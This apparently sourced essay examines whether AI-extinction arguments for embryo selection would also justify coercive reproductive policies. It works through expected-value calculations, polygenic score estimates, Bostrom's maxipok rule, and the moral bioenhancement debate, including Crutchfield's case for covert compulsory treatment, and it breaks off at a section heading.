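# Whether extinction-risk arguments for embryo selection would also justify coercive reproductive policies

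## The AI-risk case for embryo selection and the charge against it

Some people who fear that artificial intelligence will drive humanity extinct want parents to be able to use embryo selection to have more intelligent children, in the hope that some of those children will later make AI safe. Critics object that if the survival of the species is reason enough to encourage embryo selection, it would also seem to justify requiring it, deciding who may have children, or worse.

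The reasoning in dispute is expected-value reasoning, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adding up the products, and choosing the act with the highest total. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of humanity's future value. The potential loss is so large that even a slight reduction in the risk can outweigh almost any ordinary harm. The technology in dispute is reprogenetics, which lets parents influence the genes of a future child. Embryo selection is the form that clinics already sell. A couple creates several embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a laboratory scores their genomes, and the couple chooses which one to implant.

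The advocates discussed here ask for voluntary measures, meaning research, legal permission, information and subsidies that leave parents free to refuse embryo selection without penalty. The question is whether their argument would also justify coercion.

### Why smarter children might lower the risk

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen has made the case most fully. He is a mathematician who spent seven years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on preventing advanced AI from destroying humanity. According to Mother Jones (2026), he concluded that he was not smart enough to solve the problem, and he doubts that anyone currently is. In late 2024 he founded the Berkeley Genomics Project to build a case for editing the genes of human embryos.

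Benson-Tilsen's argument starts from alignment, the problem of making advanced AI do what people intend. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) holds that people now alive cannot solve it in the few decades available. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025; HIA means human intelligence amplification) argues that this is partly because alignment allows only one attempt. Engineers normally learn from failures, but in his view a superhuman AI that goes wrong kills everyone, so the theory has to be right beforehand. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take much the same position. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the problem as probably solvable in principle but far beyond today's researchers, and suggests that people "one or two steps beyond Einstein" might manage it.

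The next step in the argument is that more intelligent people would either solve alignment or find another way to avert the danger from AI. Benson-Tilsen writes in *New cause area* (2026) that he does not know which of the two matters more, and that he has become pessimistic about alignment. The other ways include designing better treaties and institutions for restraining AI, which are also hard intellectual problems. They also include removing the motive to build superhuman AI. If millions of gifted people were already curing cancer and slowing ageing, companies would find it harder to justify gambling on superhuman AI to get the same benefits.

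Benson-Tilsen's *Overview* compares several methods of increasing human intelligence. Simulating a human brain on a computer might itself produce a dangerous AI. He estimates that editing the genes of adult brain cells could, optimistically, add at most two or three standard deviations (30 to 45 IQ points). Linking brain areas with electrodes would probably take over a million connections, and current implants provide fewer than ten thousand. He favors germline engineering, which is making a baby from a cell whose genome carries many variants associated with high IQ. Its main advantage is that researchers don't need to understand how a brain produces intelligence, because they can compare the genomes of living people to see which variants are associated with higher scores.

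Children born through embryo selection would have to grow up before they could help reduce AI risk. One commenter on *New cause area* put the delay at 20 to 25 years and thought AI would arrive first. Benson-Tilsen answered that 15 to 20 years might be enough, since the mathematician John von Neumann was doing important work at about 20, and that nobody should be very confident of AI within 15 years. He guesses that getting the technology in 40 years instead of 50 would cut existential risk by about a percentage point. He also puts a pause or slowdown in AI development first, and regards producing smarter people as the purpose of the pause. That ordering is hard to avoid, because anyone who expects superhuman AI within a few years can accept every other step of the argument and still find the case worthless unless governments hold AI back for a generation.

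In *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), Benson-Tilsen collects reasons why smarter people might make extinction more likely. Research that makes AI more capable can easily use extra talent because experiments give quick feedback, new ideas combine with old ones, and many people can work in parallel. All of this is much less true of alignment research. A commenter added that millions of people already have IQs above 145 and almost none of them work on AI risk. Benson-Tilsen still expects a net benefit, but any argument for compulsion that relies on this benefit is open to the same doubt.

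### What embryo selection can do now

Intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants, each with a tiny effect. A polygenic score adds those effects into one prediction. A laboratory takes a few cells from each embryo, reads the DNA and computes the score. The company Genomic Prediction announced the first baby chosen this way in 2021, though it selected only for health. Selection for IQ became available in 2025, when the companies Nucleus and Herasight began offering it, according to *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* (2025), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

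Herasight, which sells the test, has published the most recent estimate of the gain, an average of six IQ points when parents choose the best of five embryos. Older and more independent estimates are lower. Karavani and colleagues (*Cell*, 2019) calculated a gain of about 2.5 points from five embryos. Mother Jones cites that figure alongside the psychologist Sophie von Stumm's verdict of "a very minimal gain". In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev estimated six points from ten embryos and treated that as an upper bound.

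A short formula shows where these numbers part ways:

expected gain ≈ 15 × r × √½ × E(n)

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and r is the correlation between the score and IQ after controlling for family background. The formula includes √½ because the genetic variance among siblings is only half that in the population. E(n) is how far the best of n random draws lies above the average, in standard deviations, which is about 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. Gusev assumed that the best possible score of this type would explain 14% of the variance in IQ, so r is 0.37 and ten embryos give six points. Five would give about 4.6. The scores available when he wrote explained 4.9%, which gives 2.7 points from five embryos, close to the 2019 figure. To get six points from five embryos, a score would have to explain about 24%.

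So Herasight's claim can be right only if Gusev's ceiling is wrong, which it may be. Short IQ tests are noisy, and a genetic score that predicts a noisy test poorly can predict the underlying ability rather better. A gain of three to six IQ points from choosing among five embryos seems a fair estimate for now, assuming the chosen embryo leads to a birth, which IVF does not guarantee. For comparison, Gusev notes that a person's IQ score typically shifts by eight points on a retest a month later.

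The AI-risk case requires far more than this. Benson-Tilsen uses "strong" amplification to mean gains of 30 or 50 IQ points, and his stated goal is many people seven standard deviations above the mean. That is an IQ of about 205, expected in one person in a trillion, so probably nobody has ever had one. He calculates that germline engineering could add 50 points. The methods he has in mind do not yet work in humans, because nobody knows how to give an engineered cell the chemical markings on its DNA needed for healthy development.

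A rough calculation shows how much the size of the gain matters. If every child gained six IQ points and the spread of scores stayed the same, the share of people above 145 would rise from about 1 in 740 to 1 in 215. The share above 205 would rise to about 1 in 50 billion, which is still effectively nobody. With a 50-point gain, the share above 205 would be about 1 in 8,000, so two million families using the technology could expect about 250 such children. (The bell curve is unreliable that far out, but the contrast is too large to depend on it.) Today's embryo selection could help only by making moderately gifted people more common, and only if very large numbers of parents used it. A strong technology might need only a minority of willing parents, so the case for compulsion depends on which technology a critic has in mind.

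### Three kinds of coercion

A coercive reproductive policy uses law or force to make people use a reproductive technology, to stop them from having children, or to make them have children. Critics often group all three under the word "eugenics", but each takes away a different freedom and relates differently to AI risk.

A mandate is a legal duty on parents to use embryo selection or another reprogenetic method. People could still have children, but not in the ordinary way. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* points out that only 2 to 3% of American babies come from IVF. A mandate would impose a heavy burden by putting almost every prospective mother through IVF, which involves weeks of hormones, one minor surgery to collect the eggs and another to implant an embryo.

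Restrictions on who may reproduce, such as licences, birth limits and forced sterilisation, take away parenthood itself. Several states carried out forced sterilisation in the twentieth century. The connection between such restrictions and the AI-risk argument is weaker than it first looks, because preventing births can raise a population's average IQ without adding anyone able to solve alignment. Justifying restrictions on these grounds would take a further premise, such as that less intelligent majorities get in the way of the gifted. Malcolm Collins, a pronatalist who invested early in the embryo-editing company Bootstrap Bio, made a similar claim in 2024 when he complained that "the dumb ones" would elect governments that hamper geniuses. In that complaint, he objected to who has children but did not call for force.

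Compelled reproduction or gamete donation would force selected people to have children or give up eggs or sperm. It is probably the most repugnant of the three, and it fits the aim of the AI-risk argument more closely than restrictions do, because it would add births among the people whose children advocates expect to be most gifted.

Coercive policies are harder to distinguish from voluntary ones when money is involved. In *Downside risks of genomic selection* (2022), Benson-Tilsen counts paying people to reproduce, or not to, as a less transparent form of coercion when the payer's aim is to shape the gene pool. A subsidy that any couple may take or ignore counts as voluntary in this report.

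### Reductio and slippery slope

The charge is a reductio: it rejects a line of reasoning because the same reasoning leads to an unacceptable conclusion. Laid out in steps, it runs:

1. We ought to do whatever has the highest expected value, and existential risk dominates the calculation.
2. Compelling people to use reprogenetics, or controlling who reproduces, would have a higher expected value than voluntary measures.
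3. So we ought to compel them.

The critic thinks the third line is plainly false and concludes that the first must be rejected. If the first line was the only support for encouraging embryo selection, rejecting it leaves no support for doing so.

An advocate can reply in two ways. One is to reject the conclusion, either because compulsion would backfire, which makes the second line false, or because the advocate never held the first line in so strong a form. Someone can consistently think that lowering existential risk is very important and that nobody may do certain things to people to lower it. The other is to accept that compulsion would be justified.

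A slippery slope argument instead predicts that accepting one policy will cause a worse one to follow. Benson-Tilsen gives a version in *Downside risks*: open, voluntary selection could convince everyone that manipulating the gene pool is acceptable, and the public, which does not draw careful political distinctions, might then accept coercion too. History and the behavior of governments provide evidence for or against this prediction. Israel pays for IVF and genetic testing for up to two live births per family, and Mother Jones mentions no obligation to use either. Benson-Tilsen observes in *New cause area* that dictatorships could already force IVF and embryo testing on their subjects and, as far as he knows, do not. This is mild evidence against the slope. He concedes that the temptation would grow as the technology improved, but the current gain of three to six points per child gives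 governments little incentive for coercion.

None of that evidence bears on the reductio, which depends on whether its premises are true and whether advocates are committed to them. The AI-risk argument might imply that governments should compel embryo selection even if none ever does. And if a government did impose it, say to compete with a rival state, the prediction would be correct, but that wouldn't show what the AI-risk argument implies.

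### Who presses the charge

The logical half of the charge appears in general criticism of existential-risk thinking. In *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* (Truthdig, 2023), the philosopher Émile P. Torres objects that expected-value reasoning about extinction could support "all manner of absurd conclusions". For example, if someone warned that your next sneeze would blow up the universe, the warning would almost certainly be false, but the possible loss is so vast that by this reasoning you should never sneeze again. Torres also quotes Yudkowsky, who was asked how many people may die to prevent superhuman AI and answered that there should be enough survivors to form a viable reproductive population. His answer concerns war, not reproduction, but it shows a prominent advocate accepting an extreme conclusion of this reasoning.

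The essay does not discuss embryo selection. People who raise coercion in connection with embryo selection, such as the commenters on *New cause area*, mostly predict how the technology will be used. One told Benson-Tilsen that he would have little say over how societies used it once it existed. Another expected dictatorships to impose traits on their citizens and democracies to respond with "mandatory" enhancements of their own. These are slippery slope arguments, and neither commenter claims that the AI-risk case itself implies compulsion. Benson-Tilsen comes closer to the reductio when he warns, in the same discussion, against letting "some supposed benefit to humanity" justify coercing people's reproductive choices. He opposes such coercion and has proposed safeguards against it.

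Torres's sneeze example is a poor model for the charge about coercion in one respect. The example pairs a minute probability with an enormous loss, so advocates can reply that they do not think the probability is minute. Benson-Tilsen puts the odds of AI turning on humanity at around 20% by 2050. That reply does not help against the charge about coercion, because the likelier the catastrophe, the more an effective policy of compulsion would be worth.

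## How the expected-value calculation reaches mandates

The charge of coercion is hardest to answer when critics build it from beliefs that advocates of embryo selection already hold. It needs five premises:

1. Human extinction would be enormously bad.
2. More people of exceptional intelligence would make extinction less likely.
3. The more parents use reprogenetics, the further the probability of extinction falls.
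4. A mandate would lead more parents to use it than voluntary measures would.
5. We ought to do whatever has the highest expected value.

Together these imply that a government ought to impose a mandate, unless the harm to the people it coerces outweighs the gain in safety.

Anyone who makes the AI-risk case already believes that extinction would be terrible and that smarter people would help prevent it. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen supports the second belief with a short argument taken from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work on enhancement. Hardly anyone thinks making humanity less intelligent would reduce the risk, and it would be a strange coincidence if today's level of intelligence were exactly the safest one, so raising it would probably help. Benson-Tilsen says this is not a proof, and he has since collected reasons why raising intelligence might increase the risk instead.

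Benson-Tilsen also gives two reasons for wanting many people to benefit. First, if only a few have access to a technology that makes people more capable, a minority with bad aims could capture it and escape society's control. If everyone becomes more capable, so does the large majority that would prefer nobody built dangerous AI. Second, wisdom, creativity and persistence are harder to select for than IQ, so they would have to appear by chance among the gifted, which is more likely in a larger group. He concludes that reprogenetics should be cheap and widely available. But by this reasoning, availability helps mainly because parents then use the technology, and a critic can point out that more parents would use it if the law required them to than if it were merely offered.

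Few parents now use IVF, so the premise that a mandate would increase the use of embryo selection is the least controversial of the five. It leaves open whether wider use would make extinction less likely and whether compulsion would backfire.

### When a mandate comes out ahead

On these premises, a mandate has a higher expected value than voluntary measures when

(extra fall in extinction probability) × (value at stake) > (people coerced) × (harm to each)

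"Extra" means beyond what voluntary measures would achieve, so if subsidies had already persuaded most parents, only the mandate's effect on the rest would count in its favor. Both sides also need the same unit, such as lives. A harm of 0.1 lives then means that coercing someone is a tenth as bad as killing them. The formula leaves out money and the health benefits of embryo selection, which would complicate the comparison without changing its form.

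Suppose, as an invented example, that a mandate would cut the probability of extinction by 0.05 percentage points more than voluntary measures would, and would coerce 100 million people. If we count only the 8.2 billion people now alive, the mandate would save 0.0005 × 8.2 billion = 4.1 million lives in expectation. That is 0.041 lives per person coerced, so the expected benefit exceeds the harm if coercing someone is less than about 4% as bad as killing them. For a parent with 50 years left to live, this threshold is equivalent to losing about two years of life.

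People will disagree about whether compulsory IVF is as bad as that. The treatment takes only weeks, but forced surgery is a serious assault, and the law would also take away a choice that many people consider among the most important in their lives. The answer also depends on the inputs. If the mandate cut the risk by 0.005 points instead of 0.05, the break-even harm would fall to about two and a half months of life, and most people would probably say the mandate fails.

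The calculation can also include future people. Bostrom has estimated that at least 10^16 people (ten million billion) could live in the future if humanity survives. On that figure, the same mandate saves five trillion lives in expectation, and the break-even harm is 50,000 lives per person coerced. Nothing a government could do to one person is as bad as 50,000 deaths, so no harm to the coerced could outweigh the gain. Even if coercion were as bad as death for all 100 million of them, reducing the probability of extinction by just over a millionth of a percentage point would justify it.

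The formula is not specific to embryo selection, either. A critic can extend the charge to "or worse" simply by replacing the mandate with forced sterilisation or compelled reproduction. With 10^16 lives on the left-hand side, both policies would pass if each lowered the risk by even a minute amount.

### How much the risk might fall

The 0.05 points in the example are made up, and the real figure seems very hard to estimate well. The closest thing to an estimate is Benson-Tilsen's guess in *New cause area* that speeding up reprogenetics could reduce existential risk by "like a percentage point or something".

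His argument depends on when humanity would escape the danger from AI. Suppose this would otherwise take 50 years, but faster reprogenetics shortens it to 40. The gain is the probability that AI would have destroyed humanity between years 40 and 50. If the yearly chance of destruction is 10%, humanity has a 1.5% chance of lasting 40 years and a 0.5% chance of lasting 50, so the gain is about one percentage point. If the yearly chance is 5%, humanity's chances of lasting that long are 12.9% and 7.7%, and the gain is about five points. In these examples, the higher yearly risk makes the gain smaller because humanity is less likely to survive long enough to benefit.

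*The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022), an earlier post by Benson-Tilsen, has a fuller model that allows for uncertainty about how long the work will take:

gain = ∫ f(t) × [F(t + s₂) − F(t + s₁)] dt

Here s₁ and s₂ are the earlier and later starting dates, f(t) is the probability density for the plan taking t years to finish, and F is the probability that AI has destroyed humanity by a given date. In his main example, the yearly chance of destruction is 5%. Once a method of amplifying intelligence exists, the children take 20 years to grow up and then have to work through ten stages of research in sequence, each taking two years on average. Having the method in 10 years instead of 20 lowers the risk by 3.2 percentage points, and having it in 5 years instead of 10 lowers it by 2.3 points.

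These numbers are optimistic. The model assumes that AI will destroy humanity unless the plan works, and that the amplified people will eventually solve alignment. Benson-Tilsen says that readers should scale the results down for both assumptions, and he has since called some of the background assumptions "rather questionable". If there were a 50% chance that humanity would survive without the plan, and a 50% chance that the amplified people would fail to solve alignment, the 3.2 points would shrink to 0.8. "A percentage point or something" is therefore a reasonable summary of his model if one accepts odds like these.

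A critic can't simply insert this estimate into the formula for a mandate, because it concerns how soon the technology arrives, and a mandate would change how many parents use it. Still, one point for ten years is 0.05 points for six months, so the invented mandate would do as much good as bringing the technology forward by half a year. Someone who thinks acceleration matters this much can't dismiss 0.05 points as too small to care about, but they can say that compulsory use of today's embryo selection, with its gain of three to six IQ points, would probably achieve far less.

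### How much is at stake

The jump from 0.041 lives to 50,000 comes entirely from counting people who do not yet exist. Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, estimated how many such people there could be in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He supposed that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time. If each lives for about a century, that makes 10^16 lives. He considered this conservative because it ignores space settlement and minds that could run on computers. Even with this estimate, he calculated that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred times as much as saving a million lives.

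Many people reject this way of counting. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object that the study of existential risk measures catastrophe by the loss of vast amounts of future value. They say this rests on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions that most people do not share. (Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limitations, and longtermists give great moral weight to the far future.) Torres argues in Truthdig that nobody need care whether enormous numbers of future digital people come into existence. But Torres adds that we should care about extinction in the ordinary sense, since it would kill us and everyone we know. That concern alone puts 8.2 billion lives into the formula, and the invented mandate might still pass. A critic who counts only living people can therefore still press the reductio, but whether it succeeds depends on the particular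 numbers.

The philosopher David Thorstad raises a different objection, which does not depend on ignoring future people. His paper *High risk, low reward*, which Riley Harris has summarised for the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. In simplified form, he argues that severe risk makes the expected future short. If humanity faces a 20% chance of extinction in every century, surviving this one gives it an expected future of only about five centuries, counting the present one. At ten billion lives per century, that is 50 billion lives, far fewer than Bostrom's figure of 10^16. To reach that figure with a billion people alive at a time, the risk would have to fall to about one in ten million per century and stay there.

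| What counts | Lives at stake | Expected lives saved by the invented mandate | Break-even harm per person coerced |
|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 8.2 billion | 4.1 million | 0.041 lives |
| Future people, with a 20% risk every century | 50 billion | 25 million | 0.25 lives |
| Bostrom's conservative estimate | 10^16 | 5 trillion | 50,000 lives |

Advocates can answer that AI is a one-time danger, and that humanity would be safe after surviving it. Even a 1% chance that the risk becomes negligible once AI is safe leaves about 10^14 expected future lives and a break-even harm of 500 lives per person. The chance would have to be around one in a million before future people counted for no more than those now alive. Thorstad's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt the 50,000 figure, but anyone who gives some credence to a long and safe future, and simply multiplies that probability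 by the number of lives, will still calculate an expected benefit far larger than any harm to the people coerced.

### Maxipok and "at any cost"

Bostrom's 2013 paper also contains a rule he called maxipok: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. If taken as a command, maxipok would require any mandate that reduced the risk even slightly, whatever the mandate did to people.

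Bostrom offered maxipok as a rule of thumb, not a command, for people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity as a whole, and the paper is largely about where such people should direct their efforts. He added that the rule is not absolutely valid, because there are moral ends other than preventing existential catastrophe. Accepting maxipok therefore does not commit someone to mandates. The caveat is less helpful for deciding when the other ends should take priority, because Bostrom did not say how much weight they have.

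Critics often read Bostrom more harshly. Torres quotes him as saying that existential risks "must be avoided at any cost". The quotation is genuine, but it comes from *Transhumanist Values* (Bostrom 2005), not the 2013 paper. Bostrom was listing what the transhumanist project would need in order to succeed, and he called global security its most "nonnegotiable" requirement. On the next page he wrote that people should have the right to choose which enhancement technologies to use, "if any", and that imposing a single standard on everyone would be morally unacceptable. He cited the eugenics movement and Soviet totalitarianism as reasons to distrust central plans for making better people. He also rejected painlessly killing everyone and replacing them with an equal number of similar people, arguing that human beings are not disposable.

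So "at any cost" misrepresents Bostrom's position on enhancement if it means that he would accept compulsion. But he allowed in the essay that freedom of choice might need restricting where one person's choice substantially affects others. In the invented example, if every coerced couple contributes equally, each refusal to use embryo selection leads to the loss of a fraction of a life among other people on the smaller count and tens of thousands of lives on the larger one. A critic could argue that the larger figure is plainly substantial, so Bostrom's exception applies. Bostrom did not discuss such a case or rule out this inference, though his warning about central planning suggests that he would have resisted it.

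Maxipok and expected value can also give different answers. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, imagines that terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk but lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural and moral diversity, making the whole future 5% less valuable. Someone following maxipok would choose the world government, but someone maximising expected value would reject it, because a 99% chance of the better future is worth 0.99, while a guaranteed worse future is worth 0.95.

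A mandate that cuts the risk of extinction from 20% to 19.95% is worth having only if it makes the surviving future worse by no more than about one part in 1,600. A government that won permanent control over reproduction might easily do more damage than that. Assuming more future lives does not strengthen the case for the mandate, because the gain and the loss both grow with the number of lives. Maxipok remains a good guide if, as Bostrom suggested, likely futures are nearly all either very good or very bad, so that differences among the good ones don't matter much. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that likely futures probably don't divide this way. If that is right, even someone who cares only about the far future has to consider what kind of society the mandate would leave behind.

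### From encouraging to requiring

The formula also shows why the case for voluntary measures needs fewer premises than the case for mandates. Voluntary measures coerce nobody, so the right-hand side is zero, and any reduction in the probability of extinction is a reason in their favor, leaving aside money and side effects. Only the case for mandates requires deciding how many lives would justify forcing a woman through IVF. It settles that question by assuming that we ought to do whatever has the highest expected value. Under that assumption, a large enough benefit can always outweigh the harm of coercion, as it can any other harm.

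Without that premise, the rest of the argument shows only that a mandate might save a great many lives in expectation. That would be a reason for a mandate, perhaps a strong one, but it would not follow that a government ought to impose one, or even that it may.

Kidney donation has the same structure. People die because too few others donate. Most people can live well with one kidney, and a law that forced healthy adults to give one up would probably save more years of life than it took away. Someone can think the shortage is a strong reason to encourage donation without supporting forced removal. They may believe that we should do as much good as we can by acceptable means, and that taking organs by force is not one of them. An advocate of embryo selection can likewise believe that the risk of extinction is a strong reason for research, information and subsidies, but that coercion is not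 an acceptable way to reduce it. This position does not imply that we must always do whatever has the highest expected value.

Critics sometimes attribute that premise to people who argue on different grounds. First Things' *Eugenics Under the Flag of Choice* discusses columnist Ross Douthat's interview with Noor Siddiqui, the founder of the embryo-screening company Orchid. Siddiqui says repeatedly that her company helps parents make choices. The essay replies that the "utilitarian logic" of embryo selection will not stop at free choice. That might be a fair prediction about society, but it fails as a criticism of Siddiqui's argument, because her appeal to parents' freedom is also a reason against mandates.

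Benson-Tilsen is a harder case because he does appeal to extinction. In the discussion of *New cause area*, he explains that he would not decide about reprogenetics by counting the countries likely to use it well and those likely to use it badly, because he is not trying to be "straightforwardly" consequentialist (a consequentialist judges acts only by their results). In the post itself, he sympathises with people who are uneasy about pursuing a controversial technology purely because of existential risk, and says that anyone who does so should check whether supposedly good reasons are leading them to do "bad things in bad ways". These remarks are incompatible with the view that expected value settles everything, though they don't amount to a theory of when coercion is wrong.

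The charge is stronger against people who rely on the size of the numbers. Suppose someone argues that donors should fund reprogenetics instead of malaria nets because 10^16 future lives outweigh anything that nets could achieve. A critic can fairly ask why those lives do not also outweigh a woman's refusal to undergo IVF. The advocate can answer that forced treatment violates her rights, whereas choosing one charity over another violates nobody's. That answer relies on a side constraint, a moral limit on what may be done to people even when breaking it would produce more good. The advocate then has to explain why the limit holds when so many lives are at stake.

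## Philosophers who accepted compulsion: the moral enhancement debate

In *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement* (2008), Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that if scientists ever find a safe biological treatment that makes people more moral, the danger of human extinction means everyone should have to take it. They were worried mainly about weapons of mass destruction, and the treatment they proposed would not make anyone more intelligent. But critics say the AI-risk argument for embryo selection must lead to coercion in much the same way, so the debate Persson and Savulescu started helps to show whether those critics are right.

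### From weapons to compulsory treatment

Moral bioenhancement means using drugs, brain interventions or genetic changes to strengthen people's motivation to do what is right. Persson and Savulescu support it as a way to prevent "ultimate harm", an event that makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. They argue in *The Duty to be Morally Enhanced* (2017) that such an event would be indefinitely bad because it would prevent an indefinitely large number of good lives. This is close to Bostrom's view of extinction, but they don't estimate how many lives are at stake.

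Their argument starts from the claim that harming people is easier than benefiting them. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) point out that most drivers could kill several people any day by steering into a crowd, whereas few ever get the chance to save that many. Technology increases the harm people can do. Australian scientists accidentally produced a strain of mousepox that kills almost every mouse it infects, and their study appeared online. Smallpox kills about 30% of its victims, but terrorists who copied the method might make a strain that kills nearly all of them and resists the current vaccine. In *Reply to Commentaries*, Savulescu, Douglas and Persson thought that hundreds of thousands of people might be able to create such viruses within a decade or two.

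Human morality evolved in small groups whose members could affect only their immediate surroundings. People still care most about family and friends, and their sympathy hardly grows when the number of victims rises from one to a hundred. Persson and Savulescu doubt that moral education alone can fix this in time, because people often know what is right but don't do it. They think biological methods might help, since altruism seems to have a biological basis. Their evidence includes similarities in altruism between identical twins and an average difference between women and men.

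The argument for compulsion depends on who would volunteer. The 2008 paper compares moral enhancements to education and fluoride in the water, and says they should be obligatory because "those who should take them are least likely to be inclined to use them" (quoted in Rakić and Ćirković, 2016, *Confronting Existential Risks With Voluntary Moral Bioenhancement*).

Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose that 100,000 people can make a virus capable of ending humanity, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of releasing it in any given year. The risk is then about 9.5% a year. A treatment that worked perfectly on a randomly chosen 90% of these people would cut the risk to about 1% a year, which still adds up to 63% over a century. If treatment were voluntary and everyone inclined to release a virus refused it, the risk would stay at 9.5% a year no matter how many others accepted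 it.

The Prindle Institute's *Too Clever for Our Own Good?* compares leaving enhancement to individual choice with playing Russian roulette. But it also suggests that if most people took the treatment willingly, the rest might behave better too, because people pick up attitudes from those around them. This influence might work on someone drifting towards violence, but it seems less likely to reach someone who has already cut himself off from everyone else.

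The bioethicist John Harris rejected the argument from its first step. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), he recalled the passenger who overpowered a bomber on a flight to Detroit in 2009 and probably saved all 290 people aboard. He added that vaccines save lives as fast as guns take them. Persson and Savulescu answered that people are rarely in a position to stop a bomber. They also noted that eradicating smallpox took a ten-year campaign in every country, while releasing a modified virus in the world's major airports could kill as many people much sooner. They seem right. Stopping one attack also doesn't protect the world from the next, and a single successful attack could cause human extinction.

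Harris's more damaging objection is that some catastrophes do not come from bad motives. He cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who warned that in a global village there will be global village idiots. A careless scientist could start a pandemic, and an asteroid could strike whatever people's motives. Persson and Savulescu replied that they had called moral enhancement necessary, not sufficient. That answers the logical objection but weakens the case for compulsion. If half the risk comes from accidents and natural disasters that better motives would not prevent, a compulsory programme can remove at most the other half, while everyone bears the programme's full burden.

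### What Persson and Savulescu later qualified

Persson and Savulescu developed the argument in their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012). They had already conceded, in their 2011 reply to Harris, that the techniques were not imminent and might well arrive too late. According to Rakić and Ćirković, the book criticises liberalism in order to give the state a role in moral enhancement, but takes no decisive position on whether enhancement should be compulsory.

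In their 2017 paper, they describe the proposal as cautious and admit that people could misuse moral bioenhancement, that humanity would also need moral education and better laws and institutions, and that nobody yet knows whether safe and effective methods exist. The hormone oxytocin, for example, makes people more trusting and generous, but apparently only towards members of their own group. In *Reply to Commentaries*, Savulescu and colleagues add that social measures will usually be the most desirable, and that biological methods should be used once those have been exhausted.

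These qualifications mostly concern the treatment, not the principle of compulsion. The 2017 paper still does not rule out imposing moral bioenhancement without informed consent, especially on children, for whom it would probably work best. Persson and Savulescu argue that coercion is not wrong in itself, since every liberal democracy punishes murder, rape and theft, and parents inevitably coerce their children. The comparison with criminal law is loose, though, because a law against murder threatens everyone with punishment but punishes only those who break it, whereas compulsory enhancement would alter people who have done nothing wrong because a few of them might do wrong later.

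Between 2008 and 2017, Persson and Savulescu moved from saying that safe moral enhancement should be compulsory to saying that compulsion could sometimes be justified. Critics who quote only the 2008 passage overstate their later position, but it would be just as misleading to say that they had rejected compulsion altogether.

### Compulsory and secret

The bioethicist Parker Crutchfield takes the argument further in *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert*. If governments ought to make everyone take moral bioenhancement, he argues, they ought to do it without telling anyone. The reasoning runs:

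1. Ultimate harm would be so bad that no cost of preventing it could be greater.
2. Moral bioenhancement is necessary to prevent it.
3. Moral bioenhancement is safe and effective.
4. So moral bioenhancement should be compulsory.
5. A compulsory programme would protect whole populations, so it is a matter of public health, and public-health ethics should govern it.
6. By the standards of public-health ethics, a secret programme would be better than an open one.
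7. So the programme should be secret.

Crutchfield assumes the second and third premises and argues that a compulsory programme should be secret. He does not try to prove that compulsion is right. The fifth premise matters because public-health ethics allows more restriction of liberty than ordinary medical ethics does. For example, doctors may isolate a patient who is highly infectious, but not one who is merely very ill.

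To support the sixth premise, Crutchfield imagines two programmes that give children the enhancement along with their vaccinations. In one, neither the children nor their parents ever find out. This secret programme would reach more people, because nobody can refuse a treatment they don't know about, and nobody would suffer from knowing that the state had altered them. The government would not need fines or prison to enforce it, which Crutchfield counts as a gain for liberty. Rich families could not avoid the enhancement by paying fines, which he counts as a gain for equality and fairness.

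Crutchfield even argues that secrecy is better for autonomy. In his view, a person who learns that the government implanted some of her values will find it hard to regard them as her own, but she can embrace them if she never finds out. He grants that an open programme would be better for transparency and solidarity, and possibly for trust, but he judges these less important than utility, liberty, equality and fairness.

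The comparison depends heavily on what counts as liberty. On Crutchfield's measure, a programme that nobody can refuse does well because nobody has to be punished for refusing. Many people would say that those treated had lost more liberty, since they never had the chance to object. The ethical frameworks he relies on also support his case less than he suggests. One permits officials to override liberty only if they justify doing so publicly, and another requires transparency, whereas Crutchfield mostly treats openness as one value to weigh against others.

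He is also less committed to the first premise than its wording implies. He suggests that a 50% chance of ultimate harm would justify starting the programme, but a 0.1% chance would not. If nothing could be worse than ultimate harm, even a 0.1% chance of it ought to justify a great deal. On Bostrom's figure of 10^16 future lives, removing that chance would save ten trillion lives in expectation. So although the author is willing to dose the whole population in secret, he seems to think that a catastrophe must be reasonably likely before it justifies compulsion.

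Crutchfield argues that if moral enhancement should be compulsory, it should also be secret. He acknowledges that someone who finds secret dosing intolerable can conclude instead that moral enhancement should not be compulsory. This response is a reductio of the same form as the charge against embryo selection.

### Either everyone or no one

In *Moral bioenhancement and agential risks* (2017), Torres argues that moral enhancement would make some kinds of malicious people less dangerous and others more dangerous, and concludes that it should be either compulsory or unavailable to the public. Six years later, Torres objected that expected-value reasoning about extinction supports absurd conclusions.

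A hypothetical case shows how the two claims might fit together. Stronger compassion could restrain a sadist but embolden someone who wants to end humanity to spare other animals from suffering. If enhancement were optional, the sadist would probably decline it and the other person might accept it, which is the worst combination. Compulsion would at least restrain the sadist, and a ban would avoid emboldening the other person. Which policy is better depends on how many people there are of each kind. Torres's conclusion therefore rules out free choice without favoring compulsion over a ban.

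### The freedom to do wrong

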